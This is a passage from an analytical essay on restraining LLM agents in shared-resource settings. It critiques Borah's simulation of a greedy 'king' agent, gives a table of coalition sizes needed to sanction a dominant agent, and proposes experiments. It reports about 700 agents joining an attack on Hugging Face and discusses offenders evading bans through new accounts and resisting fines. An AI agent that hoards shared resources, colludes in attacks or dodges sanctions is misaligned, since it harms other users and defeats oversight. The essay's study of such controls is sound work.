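Borah's comparison of this limit to Ostrom's graduated sanctions is misleading. A graduated sanction requires somebody to notice a breach, decide who did it and impose the penalty, whereas a limit built into the rules makes the breach impossible. A boss that takes $30 in every round has broken no rule, however much harm it does. As Borah acknowledges, nobody in the simulation could punish, negotiate or form a coalition, so it can't show whether the peasants could have restrained a king.

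It does support building limits into platforms. Lee and colleagues suggest allocation caps for a similar problem, in which agents working for rich users take most of a scarce resource. The cap has to be low enough, because four agents taking $30 each would empty the pool in one round, while a cap of $15 would have made collapse impossible. A tight cap is wasteful, though, because an agent that needs $20 this month can't use the $10 that another leaves.

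### How many must join in

A penalty restrains an agent only if the agent can't block it or easily absorb it, and a strong agent has several ways to do both. If the others refuse to trade with it, it can supply itself. If they vote against it, it may control enough accounts to win. If they bid against it for machines, it can outbid them. In each case, the agents imposing the penalty must together be stronger than the offender.

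An offender that controls a share *S* of the resource leaves 1 − *S* to everyone else. If strength means the share an agent controls, the agents who act against the offender must together hold more than *S*/(1 − *S*) of that remainder to outweigh it.

| Offender's share | Share of the others' strength that must join |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 11% |
| 20% | More than 25% |
| 30% | More than 43% |
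| 40% | More than 67% |
| 45% | More than 82% |
| 50% | Impossible |

The fraction of the other agents that must join a coalition rises slowly at first and then steeply as the offender's share grows, which makes second-order free-riding more dangerous. A coalition can succeed against an offender with 10 percent even if nearly nine in ten of the others stay out, but it fails against one with 40 percent if a third of them do. An agent that expects the coalition to fail has good reason not to join, because the offender may retaliate against those who joined. A platform could ease this fear by collecting pledges in secret and acting only once they add up to enough.

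The same applies to a group of offenders. About 700 of the 1,200 agents, or 58 percent, took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. If strength had depended on numbers alone, the other 500 could not have stopped them even together.

Not every enforcer needs to be strong in this sense, since a company can turn off an agent that runs only on its machines. But an enforcer with that much power is like Borah's king, because it moves last and nobody can limit what it takes. Valencia's farmers handled this problem by electing the syndic and letting a court drawn from other canals overrule him. A platform's customers usually can't choose who runs it or have its decisions overruled, so peer policing that relies on the platform's power is only as fair as the platform.

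### Experiments that would settle these points

Willis and colleagues' programs could test whether policing still works in large groups only if players could see who had been greedy and pay to fine them. Researchers could then run groups of 4, 64 and 256 with and without fines, along with a group of 256 divided into eight groups of 32 that each elect a representative. If welfare in large groups stayed close to 15 percent despite the fines, the doubts about scale would be justified. If it recovered in the divided group but not in the undivided one, the recovery would be due to nesting. Further runs should place a few hostile agents among the representatives to see how many it takes to undo the gain.

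To test the effect of making new names more expensive, researchers could give agents the same market several times and change only the price of a new account. With a gain of 10 and a detection chance of 0.8, breaches should become unprofitable once the price passes 12.5. LLM agents might stop well before that out of caution, or continue past it because they don't do the calculation. The test should also measure how much honest newcomers lose at each price. A more basic test, on a real platform, would be to pay testers to break a rule, accept a ban and try to come back. If the platform recognises nine in ten of them, it can apply rising penalties to most repeat offenders, but if it recognises only one in ten, nearly every offence will look like a first.

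Borah's game needs a way for the peasants to fine the king, with separate versions for a cap, a fixed fine and a rising fine. Varying the king's share of the group's punishing power from 10 to 60 percent would show whether restraint breaks down where *S*/(1 − *S*) predicts, or earlier because too few agents join in. Five runs are too few, since even 30 runs without a collapse would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 10 percent. Later versions should mix models from different companies and let the king spend its takings on resisting the fines, since a king that can't resist is easier to punish than the offenders people fear most.
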